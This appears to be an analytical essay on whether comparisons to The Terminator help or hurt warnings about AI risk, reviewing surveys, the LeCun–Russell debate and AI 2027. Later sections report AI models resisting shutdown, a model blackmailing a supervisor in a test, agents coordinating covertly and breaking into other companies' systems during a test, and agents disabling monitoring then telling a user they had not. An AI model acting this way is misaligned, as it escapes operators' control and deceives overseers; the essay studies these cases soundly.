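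Engineers are best able to check technical claims about AI, but they may dismiss a claim that sounds like a film plot before they hear the argument for it. Yudkowsky's account of their scepticism suggests why. Researchers know how much work it takes to make a program do even simple things, such as generating pictures of birds. When they hear that an AI might deceive people, they imagine that somebody would have to put in all that work to make it good at deception. Yudkowsky imagines such a researcher objecting, "This is a Hollywood plot." He answers that nobody would need to teach deception to a system that could study people for itself, because it would work out that they give more resources to a machine they believe is friendly.

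Some engineers do blame the films. Yglesias quotes a BBC article that compares the effect of *The Terminator* on fears of AI with the effect of *Jaws* on fears of sharks. The article quotes Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, as saying of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "The reality is, that's not going to happen". The article blames the films for misleading the public, but it doesn't show that engineers think less of a colleague who mentions Skynet.

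Experts sometimes judge credibility differently from other readers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how people in different fields rated sweeping statements about research findings. Psychologists and biomedical researchers found them less credible than lay readers did, while other scientists and other experts didn't differ from lay readers. Technical audiences may therefore not all share the same dislikes, and machine learning engineers may not react as psychologists do.

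Reports of how listeners react are also mixed. Another commenter, who often explained AI risk to people, said the comparison didn't usually make the risk seem less plausible to them. He said most easily separated the time travel and humanoid robots from the core concern, especially when he pointed out the differences at once, and that the film made the danger feel real when it might otherwise have seemed a curious thought experiment. His impression may come only from listeners who stayed to talk, just as Piper's may come from remembering the people who laughed.

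Even if engineers and the general public react in opposite ways, a speaker can't easily answer each group differently, because engineers listen to podcasts and legislators' staff read newspapers. A researcher who embraces a comparison to *The Terminator* on a popular programme may hear the remark quoted back at a committee hearing.

### "That is science fiction" as a dismissal

Commentators who want to calm the public also use the films. Steven Greenhut's September 2026 column for the R Street Institute, first published in the Orange County Register, is a good example because it contains a serious argument that has nothing to do with films. California had just adopted measures meant to protect children from chatbots and require disclosures. Greenhut expects their vague language to produce lawsuits, and the resulting red tape to slow useful products and shield large companies from start-ups.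 He adds that legislatures struggle to reform even the Department of Motor Vehicles' computer system, so they have no chance of controlling systems their own creators don't understand.

A reader could accept Greenhut's case against regulation and learn nothing about how dangerous AI is. His point about legislatures is even a reason to worry, because a danger is worse if governments can't control it. But the headline is that Terminators aren't coming for readers yet, "so chill over AI". Greenhut may not have chosen the headline, since newspaper editors often write them, but its reassurance comes from the film and not from his argument.

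His opening sentence works in a similar way. He writes that for "those of us steeped in dystopian movies", it's easy to start thinking about a bunker after the latest news. This suggests that his readers' alarm may come from films, and invites them to discount it before they have looked at what caused it. He doesn't accuse the Anthropic researchers of getting their fears from the same source.

Greenhut later cites a report by a British group, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that counted 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system. In one, an AI inserted fake messages into a conversation to simulate the user's consent, then told the user that the messages were the user's own. Greenhut remarks that the report reads like a scene from *Terminator* just before Skynet becomes self-aware, then immediately observes that all technologies have good and bad aspects. He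 makes the film comparison instead of asking how serious the incidents were or how the Centre counted them, though the answers might have justified some calm.

Greenhut's column is less dismissive than its headline, which is all that many people will have read. He uses the film to make the danger vivid, noting that nobody could pull the plug on Skynet because there wasn't a single plug to pull. This is a claim about software that runs on many machines at once, and engineers can assess it for real systems. He also found his own conversations with an AI agent creepy.

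People who warn about AI also dismiss scenarios as fiction. In the interview with Harris, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a leading laboratory would order an AI to make paperclips or end all war. "These are Hollywood movie plots", he says, that exist because a story's conflict requires somebody to be stupid. His reason for rejecting them is that the people at Google aren't that stupid. The researcher he imagines calls machine deception a Hollywood plot because nobody would do the work of building it. You can drop the word "Hollywood" from both arguments and still debate what developers would do. A critic who says "that is science fiction" without giving such a reason shows only that storytellers have used the idea.

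In his column *Will AI destroy humanity?*, Rich Lowry expected people to learn from the end of *The Terminator*. He also made a better argument, that ChatGPT is an impressively fast but mistake-prone version of Google and doesn't seem suited to destroying anyone. Readers can test that claim against what current systems do, though they would have to test it again for each new generation.

The dismissal may have become less effective since Piper's interview. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (October 2026), Hiltzik described extinction by AI as a scenario "once chiefly identified with the Terminator movies". He traced its current version to episodes in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and went on hacking sprees. He rejects the scenario but doesn't attribute the worry to films. On the NPR programme by Rivers and colleagues, listeners heard that the old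 films "feel more real than ever". A listener who has read about such incidents has another explanation for a researcher's worry, so a mention of Skynet should give them less reason to suspect that the worry came from films. Nobody has measured whether audiences have changed in this way.

### How AI experts reacted to four readings

Severin Field came closest to testing the audience that the forum commenter was worried about. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academic researchers, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. They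 then read one of four passages, which the survey software assigned at random:

- "Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarises the fear of misaligned AI.
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's influential warning about technology, which concentrates on technologies other than AI.
- "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid and emotional scenario of the near future.
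- A *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither existential risk nor human-level AI and served as the baseline.

Afterwards they rated how plausible and convincing the passage was, and answered the nine statements again.

Russell's passage received the most favourable ratings. Field reports that passages backed by an expert generally did better than alarmist scenarios or media pieces, but the differences between passages weren't statistically significant. Opinions about AI shifted slightly towards concern after the reading, but the shift could have been due to chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *Wired* article produced similar responses, despite the contrast between them.

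Field's survey gives the case for distance only weak support. Just 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. If their ratings varied about as much as their answers to the nine statements did, a survey of this size could reliably detect a difference between two passages only if it was roughly a full point or more on the five-point scale. A film reference could do real damage with a smaller effect. The passages also differed in author, subject and argument as well as in style, so Russell may have done best because of his reputation, his better reasoning or his less dramatic style. Field also asked people to rate the reading, not its author.

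Some written comments fit the strategic worry. When Field asked what was most implausible about the reading, one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" without evidence. Another, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". But at least as many of the published comments criticize the reading's method. A more sober style wouldn't have satisfied two participants who objected to the reading for extending past trends into the future. One of them compared it with Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from the growth of computing power.

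In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that cartoonish versions of the danger in public debate, such as *The Terminator*, may help explain why experts know so little of the technical work, but the survey didn't test this. The correlation between familiarity and opinion was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Even that link could arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Whatever effect films have had, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although experts who found the subject ridiculous may not have responded.

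### What the public thinks of AI scientists

If films had made AI researchers look incompetent, public surveys might show it. For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked a national panel of US adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The figures below are average ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is better. The climate ratings come from 1,538 respondents in November 2023, and the others from 1,716 respondents in February 2025.

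| | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |

The public rates AI scientists 0.26 points below scientists in general for competence and 0.59 points below them for trustworthiness. AI scientists scored lowest, at 2.33, on unintended consequences. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead author Dror Walter recommends responding to this unease by openly and continually assessing how well regulation works.

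Piper worried that people would find the idea of AI risk ridiculous. These Americans seem more inclined to see AI scientists as capable people who may do harm, like the scientists in films, than as cranks influenced by films. We can't conclude from this that films produced the ratings, because Walter and colleagues didn't ask about films, and news about real products could explain the distrust equally well. Respondents were also judging AI scientists as a group, most of whom build the technology, so someone who warns about AI may get quite different ratings.

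The results suggest that speakers should consider trust as well as expertise. A researcher could lose trust by seeming to use a film to frighten people, or gain it by admitting that the worry sounds like a film. A survey that measures only perceived expertise would miss both effects.

### Scientists who tell stories

There is better evidence on whether storytelling in general makes scientists look less competent. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, showed 882 Americans a blog post about climate change by an invented Professor Wilson. Some versions gave facts about heat waves, for example that they are now three times as frequent as in the 1960s, while others described a day when the heat closed his children's school. The posts also varied in whether he sounded optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about the future. Readers then rated his credibility on a seven-point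 scale.

The scientist scored an average of 4.97 both when he presented facts and when he told a personal story. With groups of 436 and 446 people, an effect of more than about 0.16 points in either direction is unlikely. Emotion didn't hurt his score either. He scored 5.01 when pessimistic, 5.02 when optimistic and 4.86 when neutral, differences that could easily be due to chance. Whether story and tone matched mattered somewhat. Readers of the personal story gave him 5.18 if he was optimistic but only 4.70 if he told it neutrally. Van Eck and van der Meer suggest that people may accept a scientist as either a neutral expert or a concerned citizen, and dislike a mixture.

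This result counts against a general rule that scientists should stick to facts, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers should mention Skynet. Professor Wilson's story was about something that had happened to him, so it gave readers no reason to think that his belief in climate change came from fiction. The case for distance depends on that inference. The credibility scale also combined competence, expertise and intelligence with honesty, sincerity and caring about society. If the story made Wilson seem less expert but warmer, the two changes could have cancelled out. Van Eck and van der Meer tested only the public, and they note that scientists may fear their colleagues' judgement more.

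*Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals* (2021) compared videos that told the same made-up story about the discovery of a new ant species. Viewers rated trust and expertise more highly when the scientist who had done the research presented it on screen. Speaking personally therefore needn't reduce a scientist's authority. But the finding may not apply to film references, because this scientist was describing her own discovery, while a researcher who mentions *The Terminator* is using someone else's story.

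Saffran, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing and influencing perceived authenticity in science communication*, tested several ways a plant scientist might write about ancient corn cobs. In one version, the researcher explained how their interest in the subject began. That comes close to an AI researcher's awkward admission that a film sparked their interest, though the film needn't be the reason for their present beliefs. But Saffran and colleagues measured whether readers found the scientist authentic, and deliberately left expertise out of their definition of authenticity. They argue that people's judgements of expertise are the most easily distorted by what they want to believe, especially on political subjects.

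### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding a film reference to a warning about AI, or removing one, changes how credible people find the speaker. Researchers have studied related questions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, gave some participants a packet of "doomsday" articles about severe risks from AI, but it measured their opinions of AI, not of the person warning them. The claim that film references make speakers less credible therefore rests on anecdotes and a plausible mechanism with one untested step.

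The test wouldn't be difficult to design. Participants would watch an interview with the same researcher making the same argument, and only the exchange about the film would vary:

| What the interviewer does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Asks for an example | Describes an ordinary program that goes wrong, with no film |
| Asks for an example | Brings up Skynet |
| Asks whether it's like *The Terminator* | Says no and explains the differences |
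| Asks whether it's like *The Terminator* | Says yes and explains which part |
| Asks whether it's like *The Terminator* | Returns to the argument without answering |

Comparing the two versions in which the interviewer asks for an example would show how much credibility a speaker loses by volunteering a film reference. The other three versions would help with the choice Piper faced, since she couldn't stop Yglesias from playing his clip. Volunteering the comparison might hurt a speaker's credibility, but accepting it after someone else has raised it might do no more harm than rejecting it.

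Participants would rate the researcher's competence, trustworthiness and warmth separately, so that a gain in one couldn't hide a loss in another. They would also say where they thought the researcher's worry came from. If the proposed mechanism is right, participants who heard the researcher mention Skynet should name films more often, and those who name films should rate the researcher as less competent.

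Another variation would test whether listeners stop weighing the argument. Half of the participants would hear a strong argument and half a weak one with an obvious gap. Participants who follow the reasoning should find the strong version much more convincing. If mentioning *The Terminator* makes them stop weighing the argument, that difference should shrink. If the difference stays the same and only their ratings of the researcher fall, the reference has hurt the researcher's standing, but participants are still weighing the argument.

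The experiment would have to include engineers and policy staff as well as the general public, and these professionals would be the hardest to recruit. Detecting a modest effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, takes about 400 people in each group. Online panels can supply that many members of the public within days. But at the 10% response rate that Field got from AI experts, comparing even two versions of the interview would mean inviting about 8,000 experts.

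## The case for accepting the comparison: what The Terminator gets right

Some people who take AI risk seriously think Piper should have told Yglesias yes. *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022) argues that, apart from the time travel, Skynet is what people who worry about AI are worried about. skluug, who claims "zero relevant expertise", relies on the two basic steps of the argument for AI risk, that AI could become more powerful than humans and that it could have different goals. Both are plausible at first hearing, and skluug thinks this is why so many writers have built stories on them. On this view, the films resemble the technical argument because they start from the same premises.

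Yglesias agreed in a Slow Boring essay he wrote in response to skluug's. A student had complained to him that clever classmates had never heard of AI safety. Most people won't read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but many have seen *The Terminator*. Yglesias himself admits he skimmed the book, and he has watched the first two films dozens of times. He is less sure that the public needs to know about the problem, and recommends the films only to those who think it does.

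### Skynet's motive

Piper and Harris objected that the machines in such stories turn on people out of spontaneous hatred. skluug replies that Skynet doesn't. In the first film, the soldier Kyle Reese explains that the military trusted its new defence computers "to run it all", and that the computers came to see everyone as a threat, including their own side. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and learns "at a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware on 29 August, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then fires its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in America.

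| In *Terminator 2* | In the technical argument |
|---|---|
| The military takes human decisions out of strategic defence | People give a system control of something dangerous |
| Skynet learns at a geometric rate | The system's abilities outgrow its operators' understanding |
| The operators try to pull the plug | People try to correct the system once it is already powerful |
| Skynet fights back | A system that isn't running can't achieve its goal, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown |
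| Skynet provokes Russia into attacking America | The system uses whatever resources will serve its purpose |

Yglesias notices that the two films describe different failures. In the first, he supposes, somebody told Skynet to eliminate threats and it classified all of humanity as a threat. This resembles Wiener's war-gaming machine, which wins by exterminating its own side. In the second film, people really are a threat to Skynet, because they are trying to switch it off.

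skluug calls this a plot about instrumental convergence, which goes a little beyond the dialogue, because neither film says what Skynet wants to survive for. Its behaviour would fit a machine that simply wants to live. HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spacecraft in *2001*, is a better example. HAL turns on the astronauts when they discuss shutting it down, and skluug points out that it believes this would jeopardise the ship's mission. The audience knows what HAL's goal is.

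Other fictional machines do hate people. A machine villain in *The Matrix* compares humanity to a plague, and skluug suspects that critics of *The Terminator* have mixed up the two films.

### What doesn't carry over

Both essays concede that most of the action in the *Terminator* films has nothing to do with AI risk. People who ask whether the danger is like *The Terminator* aren't asking about time travel, and the androids don't matter much either. The BBC article that Yglesias criticises reassured readers that AI was a long way from being able to control a body, but Skynet destroyed civilisation with missiles, which a computer can obviously fire.

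A difference that is harder to dismiss is that the humans in the film stand a chance. Reese calls Skynet "a new order of intelligence", yet its machines never do anything particularly clever, and the war is fairly even. skluug attributes this to the needs of the plot and concludes that the real danger would be "worse than Terminator". That follows only for someone who expects superintelligence, since a person who expects weaker machines could just as fairly say that the film exaggerates.

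Skynet also becomes conscious in a single moment and starts a nuclear war 25 days after it is switched on. The technical argument doesn't require consciousness, since a system can plan around an obstacle without it. The speed does match the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky and Bostrom have described, in which one system quickly becomes capable enough to endanger everyone. Other researchers expect a slower takeoff. Dylan Matthews of Vox based an article rejecting the *Terminator* comparison on two scenarios by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In one of them, people come to depend on AI systems that seek influence, and society breaks down when the systems fail. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano answered that it included control of the military, and skluug therefore counts this scenario as *Terminator*-like too. But if people came to depend on such systems gradually,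 there might be no particular day when they noticed the danger, and no single machine to unplug.

Yglesias shows how a speaker might handle the comparison in small talk. A stranger asks an AI safety researcher whether his work is about something like *The Terminator*. "Basically!" he says, and then explains that he worries about the part where a system meant to plan the country's defence decides that humanity is the threat, rather than the part with androids carrying shotguns.

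### Honesty and confusion

skluug's charge that it is dishonest to deny the likeness comes with a qualification. skluug doesn't accuse anyone of deliberate deception, only of motivated reasoning. The essay also argues that the denial won't work. People find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity, and a speaker who expects an AI might do that can't disown the silly part. Listeners who hear "it's not like *Terminator*", followed by an account of something that sounds exactly like it, will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. skluug would rather admit with good humour that the idea sounds crazy, and then stick to it.

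Whether "no" is an honest answer depends on what the speaker believes. A researcher who expects a slow loss of control, or who mainly fears people using AI against other people, can truthfully say that the danger isn't much like the film. Even Harris, in the passage skluug quotes, granted that some path could lead to armies of malicious robots, though he denied that malice would arise spontaneously. The charge of dishonesty fits only people who expect a machine to resist shutdown and kill everyone but answer the question by pointing to Schwarzenegger.

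Nobody has tested the claim about confusion, which is a prediction about how listeners will react. It is plausible, but answering only "yes" can also confuse people, which is why the researcher in Yglesias's dialogue immediately says which part of the film he means.

### The arms race

Yglesias also thinks the films get the politics right. In *Terminator 2* Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias finds this realistic because the American military competes with the Russian and Chinese militaries, and all of them are secretive and afraid of losing ground. Sabotage can set back one project, and a ban in one country lets another take the lead. He contrasts this with William Gibson's *Sprawl* novels, where a Turing Police enforces a rule against building general AI. He says the United States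 would be disarming unilaterally if it adopted such a rule alone.

The competition is real. Kellman and Bahr report that the US Defense Department is rapidly accelerating its use of AI. But the third film doesn't show that stopping Skynet is impossible, because its story required Skynet to exist. Yglesias also doesn't mention agreements between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear missiles while deeply distrusting each other, and Amodei asked for international cooperation on the pace of AI in his 2026 essay.

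Yglesias concludes that somebody has to solve the technical problem of building a safe superintelligence. The researcher in his dialogue tells the stranger that "we" should build powerful, safe systems that can pre-empt dangerous ones. Many people who fear the same danger would rather nobody built powerful systems for now. The film can help a listener picture the danger, but it is not a reason to choose building safe systems over a treaty.

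### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

Even if the film resembles the technical argument, both could be wrong about how machines would behave. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), neuroscientist Tony Zador and AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI has no reason to want to take over. They attribute HAL and Skynet to a storytelling rule that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do anything to survive, including ruling humanity.

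Zador and LeCun think people accept this rule because of their own ancestry. Among violent primates, intelligence helped individuals dominate others and reproduce, so people confuse being clever with wanting power. But intelligence is only a means of pursuing goals, and it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection. AI hasn't been through natural selection, so it can serve whatever goals people set.

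This argument works well against the idea of a machine that wakes up and wants power, which Yudkowsky also dismissed in his interview with Harris. It also works against Skynet if Skynet merely wants to live. But evolution may not be the only thing that can make a machine act to survive. Zador and LeCun say that intelligence serves goals, but they don't consider whether staying switched on would help a machine achieve them.

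### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and the replies, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, addressed that question directly. Stuart Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to earn a reward. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

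Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. So pressing is the better choice however small p is, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to make it.

Zador questioned whether pressing the button was the robot's best solution, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If somebody might still stop the robot with probability r after it presses the button, its expected reward is 1 − r, so it should press only when r is smaller than p, the probability of being stopped if it doesn't press. LeCun's main answer was that designers would put safeguards into the objective. If the robot receives a penalty c for harming a human, pressing the button yields 1 − c, and any c larger than p keeps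 the human safe. He compared omitting such safeguards to building a car without brakes.

Russell had shown that an ordinary goal can give a machine an incentive to survive, which the article overlooked. His model doesn't show that this incentive will outweigh the machine's other goals and any penalties it faces. In an interview with *Vanity Fair*, he had gone further, saying that a robot with any goal has a reason to preserve itself, and that one sent to fetch coffee would kill someone who threatened it on the way. Zador's and LeCun's replies count against that stronger claim.

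LeCun and Russell then disagreed about whether people can write good enough safeguards. LeCun said that designers should be able to add new terms to a system's objective whenever it misbehaves, and cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks years earlier. Russell took the same example as proof that intelligent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Facebook could correct its mistake because its software did nothing to prevent the correction. A system that plans ahead to achieve an objective has a reason to prevent changes to it, since with a new objective it would stop pursuing the current one. LeCun's remedy therefore works only if the system lets people apply it, and Skynet's operators face the same problem when they try to shut it down.

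Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute was about whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell wasn't. By then nobody was relying on the argument from evolution. LeCun gave serious answers to the technical argument, involving safeguards and defensive machines, but he gave them under the Facebook post. Readers of *Scientific American* got a refutation of the idea that AI would have a survival instinct, under a headline about the Terminator, and could easily have mistaken it for an answer to Russell.

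### How much the incentive predicts

Philosophers have since examined whether a machine would pursue survival just because survival would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might also have several goals. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that it would care so little about people that it would be willing to disempower all of them to achieve its other goals.

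*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. Tarsney proves that power is useful for most goals under certain definitions, but also that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless you know what it wants. The claim therefore predicts little in many situations, but it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Skynet is such an agent because it has sole charge of a nuclear arsenal, so the film illustrates the claim where it is most informative. The claim predicts much less about a chatbot with no such opportunity.

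Experiments have found something like resistance to shutdown in real models. In a study that Thorstad (2026) reviews in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and continued 88% to 95% of the time. They did so without a survival instinct from natural selection, so the lack of one doesn't guarantee that a machine will let people switch it off.

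Still, the researchers had told the models to finish the problems, and resisting shutdown was one way to obey. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3. Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time, and its rate fell to 2% only after they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad adds that the models' behaviour would not have harmed anyone, so the study provides little evidence about a machine that would have to cause a catastrophe to stay on.

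Anthropic reported a case closer to the film, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails and blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. The company later blamed online text about evil AI, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, a model can imitate self-preservation without having an evolved instinct or making the calculation Russell describes.

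### Asimov's Three Laws

Bengio summarised LeCun and Zador as saying that people would be stupid not to program the proper "laws of robotics". LeCun and Zador's article also cites Asimov. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. These laws are fictional versions of LeCun's safeguards, so they provide a test of an analogy that people use for reassurance.

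Asimov's laws fail as a specification, for a reason given in a passage Yglesias quotes. A robot that followed the First Law strictly would have to intervene against the smallest risk of the slightest harm. It would confiscate bicycles, and it couldn't perform surgery, because the first cut injures the patient. If the law was meant loosely, human judgement would have to settle when it applies, and the designers were supposed to write that judgement down. Deleting the Third Law wouldn't make the robot indifferent to survival. In "Runaround", the Second Law requires it to obey an order to fetch selenium, and it can't do that if something destroys it on the way.

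Language models have made the loose reading more practical, because they learn a good deal of human judgement from text. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours in order to test cancer cures as fast as possible. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would do this. The model refused, explaining that its aim was to save lives. But it was only answering a question, and a model that understands a rule may still break it when a goal is within reach.

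Asimov's Laws are useful in teaching because of how they fail. A student can find the problem with "through inaction" in a few minutes, without mathematics, and can't blame malice, since the robot is trying to protect people. *The Terminator* makes it much easier to blame malice. Yglesias would like to see a film of Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel*, so that journalists could explain why the Laws don't work and tell readers that researchers are looking for a version that would. If a class decides that the job is to close loopholes, as a lawyer would, a teacher can answer with Yudkowsky's point that even a well-chosen goal may not stick. Yglesias adds the political point that armies won't install the First Law because they want machines that can kill.

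### The comparison after the incidents of 2026

In 2019 LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but that is no longer true. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Bengio now fears machines with "preservation goals" of their own. LeCun, by contrast, said in an April lecture covered by Brown University (2026) that almost none of the new AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". Such an agent would do harm through ignorance, unlike Skynet, which correctly predicts how the Russians will respond to its attack.

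The July break-in at Hugging Face resembles part of the film. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, 198 of which the company's models had never solved. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to exchange messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems for answers. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might help the group. One remarked that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal was a solution. Nobody had told the agents to break in, and they did not need to hate anyone to do it. They sought access because it was useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

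Much of the rest of the plot is missing. The agents controlled no weapons and were seeking test results. Most already had the correct answer and kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. There was no moment of awakening, since the first stray message dates from 12 May and the break-in from July. No single mind was in charge, and the agents sometimes obstructed one another's work.

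Their operators' confusion is more like the film. In early July OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the system that the agents had been misusing, without realizing it had served as a message board, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. But when OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published that month, describes how OpenAI paused access to another persistent model after unwanted actions and later restored it in a limited form. Operators can still shut these systems down. Anthropic investigated four break-ins by its own models and likewise found that they had pursued the assigned exercise recklessly, but it found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to evade oversight.

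Two incidents in October came closer to the scene with the plug, because the agents weakened their own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch them off. Another removed a monitor while copying a program's design, then told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The comparison with Skynet depends on which it was, because clearer instructions should stop an agent that misunderstood what it was allowed to do, but an agent that wanted to escape correction would look for another way around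 them.

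## The case for writing new stories: AI 2027 and its critics

James Cameron designed Skynet for an action film, so anyone who compares it with a real incident has to keep setting aside things that the plot needed. Some forecasters prefer to write new stories that people can check against events. Their main argument is that writing a story forces the author to decide details that a general argument can omit, such as who would notice first if an AI escaped control, or what the government would do that week. The author may then discover that the general argument left these questions unanswered.

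The best-known result is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published on 3 April 2025. It describes how AI might go from clumsy assistants to superintelligence in under three years. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they aim for "predictive accuracy" and aren't recommending the scenario.

### Forecasts and fiction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, wrote his first scenario at a workshop run by AI Impacts, a think tank he had joined in 2019. In jasmi.news' interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he recalls that participants interpreted the exercise differently. Some invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035, chatting with her AI husband, while Kokotajlo and others started from the present and attached dates to events. His attempt grew into "What 2026 Looks Like", a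 2021 blog post. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take the post for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, and forecasts from 2021 that failed are less likely to be written about.

Kokotajlo distinguishes a scenario forecast from speculative fiction by its purpose. He says most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, and is dangerous to learn from because its authors aren't trying to represent reality correctly. A forecaster tries to guess what would happen next. This answers Bostrom's complaint about good-story bias, at least in principle, because a forecast can include a dull event if it is likely. But readers can't inspect an author's purpose, and a sincere forecaster may still be drawn to the more exciting guess.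 Readers therefore need something they can check, such as the data behind a claim or a date by which it should have come true.

Eli Lifland, another of the writers, describes a subtler problem in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always chooses the likeliest event will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. A story made only of likely events can therefore be unrealistically ordinary. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few wild events, though each one they added would have given critics something improbable to object to.

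### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland started writing *AI 2027* in early 2024. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. When they got to 2027, where events become strange, they paused to run war games and took ideas from what the players did. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the scenario drew on more than a dozen such exercises with hundreds of people. More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft. The team also wrote separate forecasts of computing power, security, timelines and the goals that AIs might acquire.

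Alexander then rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the rest of the team says that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". Kokotajlo says that the rewrite didn't change the content. That may be true of the events, but the rewrite may also have changed how confident the text sounds, because in fluent prose a guess reads much like a claim backed by months of research.

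Lifland's account also explains the story's dates. They roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, meaning the date by which he gave the event a 50% chance of having happened. By publication, his median had moved back to 2028. The team could easily change figures for computing power in a finished draft, but moving the whole story by a year would have taken a great deal of work, so they mostly left the dates alone. They still considered 2027 the single most likely year, as they stated in a note added in November 2025, but readers could understandably have taken the title for a median.

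### What happens in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AIs to speed up its own research. By early 2026, they make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. China steals OpenBrain's model in early 2027. Over the rest of that year, each AI helps build a better one, and by December OpenBrain has a superintelligence. Its systems have also become misaligned. One of them, Agent-4, seems to be sabotaging research into keeping AIs under control, and an employee leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*. A committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

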